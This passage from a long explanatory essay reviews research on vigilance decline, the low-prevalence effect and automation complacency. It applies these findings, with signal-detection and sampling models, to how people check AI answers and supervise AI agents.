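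One possible reason is that watching comes to seem less worthwhile and the alternatives more attractive. A person monitoring a screen could instead be answering a message or planning dinner, and after half an hour with little to report, she shifts her attention, often without deciding to. Rewards do improve performance, as this theory predicts. In Schwartzman and colleagues' experiment, the students who reported more motivation and interest had a smaller rise in mind wandering, although their accuracy did not decline significantly less. But the benefit of rewards is brief, according to Hemmerich and colleagues, and the airmen over the Bay of Biscay missed submarines despite the stakes. The theory is also hard to refute unless researchers measure in advance how much a person values the alternatives. Otherwise, they can explain any decline by saying that she preferred something else.

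Researchers still dispute why attention declines. Lupiáñez and colleagues, introducing a collection of new research in September 2026, conclude that no single theory explains the decline and that several causes probably interact, and Klein and Feltmate agree. For AI users, the theories differ mainly in what they predict about people who care about the task. A user checking a report for her own business should decline much like a laboratory volunteer if attention fades because mental resources run out, but she should decline less if attention depends on how much she values the task.

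### Is the laboratory to blame?

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is "iatrogenic", a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, people's attention declines because an experimenter makes them watch something they would never choose to watch, at a pace they cannot control. If he is right, the decline reflects laboratory conditions more than human attention in general.

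Attention may not always decline during long monitoring. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people do better at vigilance tasks when they control the pace. They also cite a study of mammogram reading in which readers' ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall over time. Reading mammograms resembles checking AI output in that the reader looks for rare signs in complex material and knows that a miss could be serious.

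Hemmerich and colleagues nevertheless reject Hancock's conclusion, because studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have found similar declines in realistic conditions. See's review describes several attempts to test real workers, with mixed results. At NORAD, the North American air defence command, researchers added simulated aircraft to the live display that operators used to identify planes entering Canadian airspace. Detection generally did not decline over a shift, but it did on the shift from midnight to 7 a.m.

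In another study, 42 security-camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23% of them lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. A third study put 30 ship's officers on four-hour watches in a realistic simulator. They reacted more slowly and had more lapses of attention at the end of each watch than at the beginning. The researchers measured this with a separate attention test, so the result does not show that the officers became worse at noticing other ships.

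Hancock is probably right that the standard experiment exaggerates how much attention declines for skilled people doing work they understand. But the decline also occurs outside the laboratory, especially at night and when people watch screens where little happens.

### Judging words and numbers

Most vigilance experiments use simple sights and sounds, such as a slightly brighter flash, but a person checking AI output has to judge what words and numbers mean. Psychologists call tasks that depend on the meaning of symbols "cognitive vigilance tasks", and results for these are much less consistent.

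Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, call the findings on cognitive monitoring tasks "wildly inconsistent". Several studies have found little or no change over time, while others have found an ordinary decline. In a 1984 study, participants watched pairs of digits. They detected fewer targets as time went on when they had to respond to any pair that differed by no more than one, but more when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers could not reproduce that improvement.

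Gyles and colleagues suspect that some of the declines had more to do with eyesight than thinking, because the symbols were blurred or surrounded by distractions. They designed a task with clear numbers that still required judgement. The 180 people whose results they analysed played cybersecurity officers for 12 minutes. Every 1.5 seconds they saw a set of four three-digit numbers and had to decide whether the set looked like normal network activity (averaging 490) or an attack (averaging 510). One set in five was an attack.

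Between the first four minutes and the last four, the hit rate fell by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. According to the researchers' statistical model, the share of trials on which participants were not paying attention rose from about 5% to 7%, and they became less likely to guess "attack" on those trials. But they also became better at estimating the average of the numbers, probably through practice. These three changes had small effects on the responses and partly offset each other. Users of a new AI system may likewise learn to recognize its mistakes while their attention declines.

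A twelve-minute test may be too short to show the full effect, although the same laboratory had found clear declines in visual tasks of that length. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 26 men and 26 women spend two hours watching a simulated air-traffic display for changes in the letters and numbers beside aircraft. Participants took longer to notice the changes as the session went on. This delay matters more when someone has to stop an AI agent before it sends a payment than when they are reading a finished document.

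More complicated displays do not always cause a steeper decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of information for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals from the start. A reviewer whose catch rate holds steady over a long session may therefore still be missing many errors.

### Which uses of AI resemble a watch

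Vigilance experiments since Mackworth's have shared four features, according to See. The task is continuous and lasts at least half an hour. The signals are weak but clearly perceptible to an alert observer. They are rare and come without warning. The observer's actions don't affect when they appear.

Unlike someone on a long monitoring task, a person who asks a chatbot a few questions a day has little time for her attention to decline. She reads each answer in a minute or two and then does something else, which gives her the kind of break that restored performance in Mackworth's experiment. She wrote the question and usually wants the answer, and she can slow down, reread a sentence or ask the assistant to explain a figure that looks odd. The errors are still rare and come without warning, as in a vigilance task, and some are hard to see even for an alert reader.

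The table compares her with people who use AI in other ways. None of the experiments described here tested these uses directly, so the last column is a judgement based on how closely each use matches the conditions in which detection declines.

| Use of AI | Time spent monitoring | Who sets the pace | Likely decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a few questions a day | A minute or two at a time | The user | Very small |
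| Checking a long AI-written report | An hour or more, with breaks if wanted | The user | Small to moderate |
| Reviewing a queue of AI-written replies | Most of a shift | Often a quota | Moderate to large |
| Watching an agent work, ready to stop it | As long as the agent runs | The agent | Large |

Long reports are the hardest case to judge. Shalev points out that a spelling mistake is easy to spot in a single sentence but harder in a long text. But someone reading a report is following an argument, not waiting for a pointer to jump, and can take breaks between chapters. She can also check the most important figures first, while she is fresh.

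Reviewing a queue is closer to factory inspection. An employee who approves AI-written replies for six hours sees hundreds of similar texts that she did not request, most of them acceptable. In principle she can work at her own speed, but a target of 60 replies an hour gives her one minute for each. If she falls behind, she will have to speed up and may skip the breaks that would help her most.

Supervising an AI agent comes closest to Mackworth's clock. An agent might spend an hour searching websites, filling in forms and moving files while a person watches for mistakes. The agent sets the pace, most of its steps are fine, and the supervisor has nothing to do until one goes wrong. She must then notice the mistake quickly, because an action such as a payment may be impossible to reverse. An agent that stops to ask for approval gives her something to do, but over a long coding session she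 may face so many requests that answering them becomes monotonous too.

Even where attention declines, the catch rate may fall only modestly. Suppose again that a user has a 70% chance of completing each of the three steps (checking, noticing and correcting), and so catches about 34% of errors. If a long session reduces her chance of noticing an error by a tenth, to 63%, she will catch about 31%. If she gets bored and checks only half as often, she will catch about 17%. Employers who require reviewers to take breaks may therefore benefit more from preventing skipped checks than from sharpening reviewers' attention.

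## Why rare errors are missed more often than common ones

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are rested, trying hard and free to look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If it also applies to AI output, users will catch a smaller share of errors as better models make errors rarer. Breaks can restore users' attention, but they would not remove this effect.

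### Misses rise as targets become rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked untrained volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, designed to resemble X-rays. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, so a time limit didn't cause any of the misses. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

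Researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and cancers, and even in the very easy task of finding a horizontal line among vertical ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that untrained searchers missed 40% or more of the targets in some experiments where a tenth of the trials or fewer had one.

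As targets become rarer, searchers can miss a larger share of them but a smaller number. If 500 of 1,000 pictures contain a tool and searchers miss 7% of the tools, they overlook 35. If only 10 pictures contain a tool and searchers miss 30%, they overlook 3. The number of AI errors that users miss can fall in the same way. The higher miss rate matters most when even a few missed errors would be harmful and someone is relying on the user to catch them.

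Some targets are much rarer than one in a hundred. To show an item 100 times at a rate of 0.15%, a researcher would need about 67,000 bags, more than any volunteer would sit through. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* avoided this problem by using data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game about luggage screening. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

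Detection in the game fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so a drop in frequency from 0.2% to 0.1% reduced detection by about as many percentage points as a drop from 2% to 1%. Players may have missed the rarest items partly because they had seldom seen them and didn't know what they looked like, not only because they didn't expect them. AI users are likely to have trouble with rare errors for both reasons.

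The game is a useful comparison because AI errors also come in many kinds. Suppose 5% of an assistant's responses contain a major error, split equally among 50 kinds, such as invented quotations, wrong units and outdated laws. Each kind appears in 0.1% of responses. A user who has learned to watch for invented quotations may go a year without seeing a wrong unit, then miss one when it appears. Mitroff makes a similar point about mammograms, the X-rays that doctors use to screen for breast cancer. Cancer may appear in one case in a hundred, but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer.

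### Radiologists and airport screeners

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether trained searchers, whose job is to find rare targets, resist the effect. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms with fictitious patient names into the routine work of 14 breast radiologists at a large US hospital. Half showed cancers that other doctors had confirmed, and half came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but they learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Including the test cases, about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer.

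Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, while radiologists in the clinic had missed 30% of the same cancers (15 of 50). All six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

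The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The researchers argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should care more about apparently real patients than about an experiment. But a false alarm in the session had no consequences, whereas in the clinic it would have sent a healthy woman for more tests. This alone could have made the radiologists more willing to report a cancer in the session. Wolfe, one of the researchers, suggests in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) that low prevalence may account for half of the cancers that screening misses. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on 50 cancers.

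The formulas for sensitivity and criterion give the radiologists a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, which means they demanded more evidence when cancers were rare. Their sensitivity (d′) was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the session. They may have looked less thoroughly in the clinic, but with so few cases the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

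Wolfe and other colleagues found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners in 2013. The screeners searched bags in long blocks with few threats and no feedback, and in a short block with many threats and feedback after each bag. They missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare. Feedback and the frequency of threats changed together, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed. Specialists who check slides for signs of cervical cancer also miss a larger share of abnormal cases when these are rare.

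### How rarity leads to misses

A searcher must decide whether each thing she looks at is a target and, if she hasn't found one, when to stop looking. In a model that Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010, the rarity of targets affects both decisions.

When targets are rare, a baggage screener adopts a stricter criterion for reporting one. She now takes an odd shape for a hairbrush when she would have called it a knife if half the bags held one. Conversely, Wolfe reports that when targets are very common, people miss fewer of them and make more false alarms.

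Second, she lowers her quitting threshold, which is how long she searches before deciding that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that in eye-tracking experiments, people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. In one experiment with targets on 10% of trials, participants never looked directly at the target in 76% of their misses. In the other 24%, they looked at it but did not recognise or report it. Similarly, an AI user might check the first few figures in a report, find them correct and skim the rest.

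Some misses may be slips of the finger. A participant who has pressed the "no" key 40 times in a row may press it again just as she sees a target. Participants caught some of these slips when researchers let them correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct themselves. An AI user who clicks "approve" out of habit could make the same kind of slip, but someone who is only reading a chatbot's answer could not.

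*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the low-prevalence effect would survive if people could neither quit early nor press "no". Participants watched 24 shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw a target letter. For some, a target appeared in 10% of the six-second periods, and for others in 40%. Another group searched still pictures, each shown for six seconds. The effect was about as large with moving shapes as with still pictures, so quitting early and pressing "no" by mistake cannot be its only causes.

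In a second experiment, participants looked for two letters at once, one of which appeared four times as often as the other. They were less likely to detect the rarer letter when it appeared. A general tendency to give up early would have reduced detection of both letters, so participants must have been less prepared for the rarer one. Becker and colleagues suggest that rarity raises an "activation threshold", roughly meaning that an object must look more like a target before people examine it closely. A user who often corrects an assistant's clumsy wording may likewise watch for problems with style but not for false dates.

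### Mind wandering

Searching for something that rarely appears is dull, so people may also miss rare targets because they are thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. They were not told whether their search answers were correct, so they could not blame mind wandering for an error they had just learned about.

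The low-prevalence group missed more targets. Participants in both groups were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and the drop was larger in the low-prevalence group. That group also reported more mind wandering on trials with a target. The best statistical model of these trials predicted accuracy from mind wandering alone, and adding prevalence did not improve it.

The paper's title overstates this evidence. The best model also included no effect of prevalence on mind wandering, and without one, mind wandering can't explain why one group missed more targets than the other. A separate analysis of the same trials found that prevalence affected accuracy directly. Mind wandering also can't explain two other features of the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms and decide faster that nothing is there. When participants' minds wandered,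 they made more false alarms and took longer to decide this.

In the paper itself, Dewis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that prevalence probably also has some direct effect. Their experiment still suggests that boredom makes the problem worse.

### When missing errors is rational

When targets are rare, it can be right to use a stricter criterion. Evans and colleagues compare this to doubting that a light in the sky is a flying saucer. Signal detection theory provides a way to calculate how strict the criterion should be.

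Suppose a user gets an impression of how suspicious each AI answer looks, and we place that impression on a scale, x. Correct answers average −1 and wrong answers +1, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2. An answer with a score of x is then e^(d′x) times as likely to occur among wrong answers as among correct ones. If p is the error prevalence and V is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, she should reject the answer when

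e^(d′x) × p/(1 − p) × V > 1

Taking logarithms gives the best criterion, the score above which she should reject an answer:

c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln V] / d′

If half the answers are wrong and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, c is 0. She misses 16% of the errors and rejects 16% of the correct answers. If 2% of the answers are wrong, there are 49 correct answers for each error, and c is ln(49)/2, or 1.95. She now misses about 83% of the errors, although she can tell correct answers from wrong ones as well as before.

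The strict criterion minimises her total number of mistakes. In 1,000 answers with 20 errors, it leads her to miss about 17 errors and reject about 2 correct answers. If she had kept her criterion at 0, she would have missed only 3 errors but rejected about 156 correct answers. Accepting everything without looking would produce 20 mistakes, compared with about 18 under the strict criterion, so her judgement helps very little when errors are this rare and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

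The best criterion changes if a miss is worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 49 times worse, ln V cancels ln(49) and the best criterion returns to 0. At that criterion, she catches 17 of the 20 errors but also rejects 156 correct answers. The table gives the best criterion in other cases, with d′ still at 2.

| Error prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best criterion | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
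|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | Equal | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | Equal | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 49 times | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.1% | Equal | 3.45 | 99% | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 49 times | 1.51 | 69% | 0.6% |

For an AI user, a false alarm often means only looking up an answer that turns out to be correct. If the lookup takes three minutes of her time, worth $1.50, and a missed error costs $200, a miss costs about 133 times as much as a false alarm. At 2% prevalence, her best criterion is −0.5, which means looking up nearly a third of the correct answers and missing only 7% of the errors. At 0.1%, her best criterion is 1.0, and she would miss half of the errors. High stakes can justify a lenient criterion, but as errors become rarer, the stakes must rise for it to stay justified.

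Real searchers seem to tighten their criterion less than would be optimal under the formula if the two mistakes were equally bad. If the volunteers in the 2005 experiment had no bias at 50% prevalence, their 7% miss rate implies a d′ of about 2.95. At 1% prevalence, an ideal observer with that d′ who treated both mistakes as equally bad would have missed 53% of the tools, while the volunteers missed 30%.

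The radiologists in the clinic were even further from the equal-stakes criterion, which at their level of sensitivity would have led them to miss more than 99% of the cancers. The criterion they used makes sense if missing a cancer is about 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. They had therefore already allowed for the stakes, and they still missed 30% of the cancers. Whether that is too many depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. If it is 1,000 times worse, they should have recalled many more women.

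AI users don't always bear the loss from errors they miss. A freelance writer who loses little from a mistake may require stronger evidence before flagging an error than her client would want.

### A meta-analysis of the shift

The best summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which pools 62 comparisons from 29 earlier publications. Each compared how people searched when 40% to 60% of trials had a target and when only 1% to 30% did. Most of the low rates were between 2% and 5%.

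People used a stricter criterion when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (g = −1.80). The standard deviation measures how much criteria vary from person to person. If criteria follow a normal distribution, the average person searching for rare targets was stricter than about 96% of people searching for common ones. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

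These measures come from people's yes-or-no answers, so they can't fully distinguish a stricter criterion from early quitting. Someone who looks at fewer objects will find fewer targets and mistake fewer harmless objects for targets, so her answers will look like those of someone with a stricter criterion.

The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or between medical images and pictures of luggage, objects or letters. It grew as targets became rarer, by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage-point drop in prevalence. At that rate, cutting prevalence from 5% to 1% would add only about 0.2 to a shift of around 1.8. However, few of the experiments tested prevalence below 1%, where players of the phone game did worst.

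The direction of the effect is secure, though its size could vary widely between studies. Caruso and colleagues expect 95% of future studies to find a shift between −3.50 and −0.10, so nearly all should find a stricter criterion. The average size of 1.80 may be too high. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave weak ones unpublished, but the team thinks differences in experimental design are a likelier explanation. The team had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met its criteria for inclusion.

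### Feedback and the opposite effect

In many of these experiments, the program told participants after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward answering "no" was about 0.97 standard deviations larger in these experiments than in those without feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that a "no" was correct, so participants keep learning to say "no". Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials had no clear effect, but all the evidence for this came from one publication.

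Without feedback, people may instead flag more things as the target becomes rare. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed participants dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call some purplish dots blue. Participants also judged more research proposals unethical as clearly unethical ones became rare. The researchers called this widening of a category as its members become scarce "prevalence-induced concept change."

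Later experiments suggest that feedback largely determines which effect appears. In 2021 Lyu and colleagues found that participants widened the category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. In a 2018 experiment, participants judged whether photographs of unfamiliar faces showed the same person. They missed rare mismatches more often than common ones only when they received feedback.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had participants look for a T among Ls, with targets on 80% of trials in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 participants who got feedback missed more targets in the 20% blocks. The 98 who got none showed no reliable change in misses but made more false alarms there. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and so become more willing to report one. In experiments on road hazards and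 on cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback stopped people from becoming less willing to report targets when they were rare, but did not reliably make them more willing. The blood-cell result held for experts as well as novices.

But the low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback. Participants in experiments by Becker and colleagues and by Dewis and colleagues got no feedback, and they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Both experiments compared 10% prevalence with 40% or 50%, while Cox compared 20% with 80%, so perhaps Cox's targets were never rare enough to produce the effect. People's expectations may also matter, because without feedback, even small differences in an experimenter's opening instructions can strongly affect how people search.

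### What feedback AI users get

AI users seldom learn what they have missed, so they resemble the participants without feedback. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect in jobs where people get little feedback. The jump from 7% to 30% therefore probably overestimates the increase for most users who face a similar fall in prevalence.

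But unlike a participant who gets no feedback, an AI user who checks something suspicious usually finds out whether she was right. If errors are rare, most of her suspicions will prove unfounded, and each check will have taken a few minutes. She therefore learns about her false alarms but rarely about her misses. This one-sided feedback should make her less suspicious, much as a long run of correct "no" answers does to participants in the laboratory. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI users, but it gives us reason to expect a stricter criterion for flagging errors even among people who rarely learn what they missed.

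Concept change is more likely when the judgement is a matter of degree. After a month without a rude reply, an employee who reviews AI-written replies for rudeness might begin to object to ones that are merely brisk. She would catch more borderline cases but also reject many acceptable replies. A year in a company history is either right or wrong, and broadening her idea of an error to include awkward phrasing would not help her notice that 1874 should be 1847.

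The two effects can occur together. The same reviewer might become fussier about tone, which she can judge at a glance, while checking facts less and less. Her manager would see her sending back many replies and might conclude that she was checking them carefully.

### From pictures to text and code

All the miss rates above come from tasks using pictures or moving shapes. Experiments that vary the error rate in AI-written text or code and count how many errors users catch would be much more useful, but they appear to be lacking.

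The effect may carry over to checking AI output. Wolfe (2022) compares missed typing errors in a proofread paper with missed letters in a visual search. Even in standard search experiments, people miss a clearly visible T on 5% to 10% of the trials that contain one. The face-matching experiment is also fairly similar to checking an AI summary against its source, because both involve comparing two things to find a rare mismatch. A stricter criterion is a change in what people are willing to believe, so it could affect judgements about sentences as easily as those about shapes.

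Error rates in current AI output also fall within the range that researchers have studied. A visual search display is more like a whole AI response than like a single claim, because it contains many items and at most one target. If 10% of 24-item displays contain a target, one item in 240 is a target. The leading assistants make major errors in a few responses out of a hundred, so their users face roughly the same prevalence as participants in most of the low-prevalence experiments.

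Reading differs from visual search in ways that could make rare errors easier or harder to catch. Someone who needs to understand an answer will usually read every sentence, so she is less likely to quit before reaching the error. She may also notice an error because the next paragraph contradicts it. But participants in search experiments know exactly what a target looks like, while a user doesn't know what form the next error will take. In one experiment that Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white lumps. The researchers had placed a picture of a gorilla in one set of scans, and only four radiologists reported it. A user checking the figures in an answer could overlook an equally obvious problem, such as a summary of the wrong contract.

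Code provides more feedback than prose. A programmer who runs tests on AI-written code learns within seconds whether it passes. If it nearly always does, she gets the steady confirmation that accompanied the largest shifts in laboratory experiments, and she may read the code less suspiciously. The tests will catch many errors, but she will have to find the rest by reading.

Checking an answer one claim at a time could keep a user from quitting early and should help her catch errors she would otherwise have skimmed past, but she may still miss rare ones. Becker and colleagues' participants missed rare targets even when they had no way to quit. GPT-5.2 Thinking makes about 125 claims for each wrong one, so after reading many correct claims, she may need a lot of evidence to believe that one is false.

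## How a record of correct answers reduces checking

A user may stop checking an AI's answers because they have always been right. Pilots and plant operators are tempted to do the same with automated systems that seldom fail. Psychologists call this reduced monitoring of reliable systems "automation complacency".

### Complacency, bias and justified trust

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency share three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less often than she should, and as a result she misses a failure or reacts to it too late. By this definition, an operator who ignores her screen all night is complacent only if something fails. Most people would say she was just as complacent if nothing did.

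Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Suppose an AI system lists the unusual clauses in each of a law firm's contracts. A lawyer shows automation bias if she reads "no unusual clauses" and advises her client to sign without opening the contract. If she stops checking the system's progress and so doesn't notice that it skipped six contracts, she is complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, treats the two as overlapping problems in which attention plays a central part. It reports that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

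Justified trust means relying on a system as much as its record and the stakes warrant. Most people don't check a calculator's multiplication, and nobody calls them complacent. Neither a person with justified trust nor a complacent person is checking, so an onlooker can't tell them apart without knowing how often they ought to check.

### Failures in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people each flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low throughout.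 For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. They could evidently recognise failures, but probably focused on steering the aircraft when they had to do both.

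This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and some of the steady systems had low reliability. It therefore shows that people relax when a system behaves predictably, but not that they watch a more reliable system less closely. May and colleagues tested this more directly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people in their experiment detected more failures when reliability was lower, but even then did worse than people who monitored without automation.

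Laboratory systems fail often enough for researchers to count how many failures people miss, but a real autopilot may run for years without failing. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group steered, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time. Another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple vigilance task.

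In the group with three tasks, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. Performance also fell over time in the simple vigilance task, so some of the decline in the three-task group may have been an ordinary vigilance decrement. But a vigilance decrement would not explain why people with three tasks were worse at catching the automation's failure than at catching engine malfunctions under manual control.

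Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied how higher reliability and longer experience affect monitoring. Participants again flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring a display for failures. Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to report the same two experiments. Bailey found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. In the second experiment, participants had to detect a single failure over three sessions, and their monitoring of highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience. Monitoring was impaired most on the more demanding tasks. People who trusted the automation more monitored it less well, although this correlation doesn't show that trust caused the poor monitoring.

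### Nearly perfect systems

In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people spent 40 minutes supervising three automated search feeds that made only two mistakes in total. The automation once overlooked a target, which 34% of participants noticed, and once reported a target that wasn't there, which 67% noticed. Participants who caught the mistakes had spent longer looking at the central feed and returned to it more often.

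People may find it harder to notice what an AI system leaves out than what it makes up. If a lease summary includes a pet ban that is not in the lease, the tenant can check the lease and find no ban, but if the summary leaves out a real ban, nothing in it prompts her to look for one.

Participants' trust rose when they missed the mistakes and fell when they noticed them. An AI user who misses an error may likewise trust the system more and check it less. She will then miss more errors, and the system's record will look even better to her.

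Higher reliability does not reduce monitoring in every experiment. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants detected about the same share of failures on each display, and eye-tracking showed that they divided their attention almost equally. The researchers suggest that people form one level of trust for a whole system. If so, users may trust an assistant that is excellent at grammar and poor at tax law equally on both.

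The evidence on advice is also mixed. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment in which the automation's reliability had no significant overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. When the display was highly transparent, people with the more reliable automation rejected wrong advice less often, but the effect was modest (0.43 standard deviations).

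### When looking less is the right choice

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to the term "complacency". In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they wrote that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the system's design. They argued more broadly that nobody can watch everything at once. A person with several displays has to sample them, and she should look less often at one that seldom needs her attention. Eventually something will fail while she is looking elsewhere, so a miss isn't evidence of complacency unless we know how often she should have looked.

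A simple model can supply an answer. Suppose a machine fails f times an hour on average, and each failure loses L dollars for every hour that it goes on unnoticed. Its supervisor looks every T hours, and each look costs s dollars' worth of her time. If she always recognises a failure when she looks, failures go on for T/2 hours on average before she finds them. Her total cost per hour is

s/T + f × L × T/2

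Looking less often reduces the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, so the best interval is

T = √(2s / (f × L))

Suppose an operator monitors a machine that fails once an hour, an unnoticed failure loses $40 an hour, and each check costs 5 cents. To minimize her total cost, she should check every 3 minutes. If the machine improves so that it fails once in 100 hours, she should check every 30 minutes. She then takes 15 minutes on average to notice a failure instead of 1.5, but her total cost falls from $2.00 an hour to 20 cents. If a psychologist staged failures and counted each one as missed unless she noticed it within ten minutes, she would miss two out of three. The psychologist might call her complacent even though she was checking as often as she should.

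Someone reading AI answers may even be right not to check them at all, under the rule for when a check is worthwhile. An employer who wants her to keep checking may have to pay her to do so. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites Bastani and Cachon as showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI system becomes more accurate.

Sampling can also go wrong, because people may judge the risk from very little evidence. In 2015, a team of British railway workers near Doncaster had a near miss while walking back along a line where trains were still running. They had made the same walk earlier that day without trouble, which was poor evidence that it was safe, and all of them agreed that complacency was a factor. However, "complacency" can be a convenient label for investigators. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classed "complacency and over familiarity"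 as a factor in 75% of track-worker accidents and incidents since 2005, and such a broad category does little to explain any one of them.

### Is there such a thing as too little checking?

In reply to the objection, Parasuraman and Manzey accept that complacency requires a standard, which is why the definition refers to monitoring less often than one should. They explain that people fall below this standard because other tasks compete for their attention, so people shift attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling.

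The account fits the 1993 experiment, in which the problem disappeared when participants had nothing else to do. But it does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki. A busy person *should* look less often, because each look takes her away from other work. In the model, that means a higher s and a longer T. Competing tasks draw attention away from the automation, which explains why people look less but does not show that they look too little. Experts behave in the same way as novices, but that does not show it either, since experts may have learned that frequent looks waste time.

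To tell whether people are complacent, researchers have to work out the best strategy for a task and compare people's behavior with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes one attempt, which assigned penalties to the ways people divided their attention in a flight simulation. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for their monitoring. This is better evidence of complacency than a count of misses, though it depends on the penalties the researchers chose.

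Foroughi and colleagues' participants did not sample ideally either. If each display had the same number of events and misses were equally serious, the 70% display would fail six times as often as the 95% display, and by the formula above, participants should have looked at it about 2.4 times as often. They looked at all three displays almost equally. They adjusted too little to differences in reliability, which is a different mistake from relaxing too much when a system works well.

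The objection is therefore right about many of the classic experiments, but it does not show that people check as often as they should. Anyone trying to change a user's behaviour needs to know whether she had a good reason to skip a check. Reminding her that AI makes mistakes may help if she has underestimated the risk, but it gives her no new reason to check if she has judged the risk correctly and has little to lose.

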